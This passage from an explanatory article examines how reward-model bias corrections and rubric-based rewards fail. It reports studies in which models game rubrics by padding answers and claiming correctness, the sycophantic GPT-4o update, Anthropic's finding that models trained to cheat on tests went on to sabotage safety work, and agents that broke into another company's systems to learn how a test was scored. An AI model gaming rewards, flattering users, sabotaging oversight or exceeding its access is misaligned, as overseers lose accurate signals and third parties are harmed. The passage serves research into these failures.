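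To tell the four outcomes apart, a developer needs answers from two models, one trained with the correction and one without. She compares their true quality and their averages on all the other features she considers spurious. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these two comparisons are enough, but the proof is short because they define the outcomes by those comparisons. Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest replacing full training with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, using at least two different starting models, and measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer still needs a criterion for the new answers, which is hard to obtain outside mathematics and programming, and the result covers only the features she measured.

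None of the 30 published correction methods surveyed came with this evidence. Quality fell in at least one reported setting for five of them, including one by members of the survey team. For another twelve, studies reported that quality improved after optimisation but didn't report the other features, so the bias could have moved to one of those unnoticed. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of optimised answers. No study checked whether a length correction made the trained model sound more confident.

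The smooth length curve, one of the five methods, still left reward models favouring longer answers to school mathematics problems. When Lamparth and colleagues used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to those problems, the correction lowered the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9% for the reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B.

### Training on rubrics

Since 2025, many developers have replaced the single score from a reward model with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. This makes the evaluator's features and their weights explicit. Qualities the rubric omits don't affect the reward unless the judge strays from the criteria.

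*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric may describe a good answer poorly.

They studied the first by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end. In the science runs, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

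GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. Because these mistakes are about content, a regression on word count and formatting would leave most of them in the residual, which became less valid as training went on.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three leading models chose its answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

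Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is what the rubrics rewarded. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether statements are true or that forbid something. During training, the answers met more of the presence criteria, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly fewer of the second group, down from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change raised the reward by about 13 percentage points and the second lowered it by 0.2.

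Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for particular facts and one for making no false statements. An answer with five of the facts and no errors gets 0.6, while an answer with eight of the facts and a false statement gets 0.8. A second false statement doesn't lower the score further, because the answer has already failed that criterion. If a model can't predict which facts the rubric lists, it does best by mentioning everything that might be relevant.

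The trained models' answers became longer, with more factual claims and more wrong ones. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer, but Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They haven't trained a model on rebalanced rubrics to see if the problem goes away. The judges without rubrics were also LLMs, so the study doesn't establish what doctors or patients would have preferred.

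*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same pattern in medical consultations. It also had one judge grade the same answers on two sets of criteria. The trained model had improved on criteria about coverage but become worse on criteria from physicians, so the difference must lie in the criteria. Someone asking about a baby with a fever probably wants to know quickly whether to see a doctor, but the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters in reply to such a question and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

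In these cases, a list of visible features would have given a warning. Length is on every such list, and a developer who plotted it during training would have seen it climb. Finding out that the answers were getting worse took a second criterion, because a longer answer that covers more of a medical question might well be better.

Other shortcuts are harder to anticipate. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained credit by stating in their answers that the answers were correct. The scores fell when the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. At one stage of training, for 41.2% of prompts, all eight answers received full marks. The rubric score doesn't vary among the answers to such a prompt, so it can't be a valid measure of which are better.

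Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. A fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, then earns reward less reliably. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives rubric credit only if the final answer is correct. When the researchers removed this condition, the model drifted towards listing names from the source text and its average benchmark score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, even though its total reward was higher. Because this remedy makes correctness part of the reward, it works only where a program can check the answer.

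### Failures in real systems

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in a released product. OpenAI later wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

Sycophancy can be named and, with some effort, measured, so a list of proxy features that included it would probably have caught the change. OpenAI's tests in effect left it in the residual. But adding it to a regression on users' thumbs-up clicks wouldn't have been enough. Agreement and praise would have looked like valid cues, because users do give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them or praise them. OpenAI would also have needed a criterion other than immediate approval, such as the judgement of the testers who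 had doubts.

Anthropic studied a different kind of failure in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, through documents or a prompt, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, where automated tests supplied the reward. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage work on AI safety.

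Length and formatting would have revealed little about the cheating, because a program that tricks its tests can look much like one that passes them honestly. The undeserved reward would therefore sit in the residual. Once developers know a particular trick, they can add it to the list of visible features and search for it, but the list will not include the next trick. No split of the training score could have revealed the sabotage, because it happened in other tasks and did not affect that score.

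The same study also gives an example of auditing the wrong answers. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as a correction that passes tests on prompts like those used in training but fails on other kinds.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. A model in training discovers what an evaluator rewards by trial and error over many thousands of answers. An agent that can find out how the scoring works could skip that step and supply whatever the score depends on, including features that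 no researcher has listed. Neither the proxy part nor the residual of a submitted answer's score would show how the agent learned this. To find out, METR had to examine what the agents did and wrote to one another during the test.
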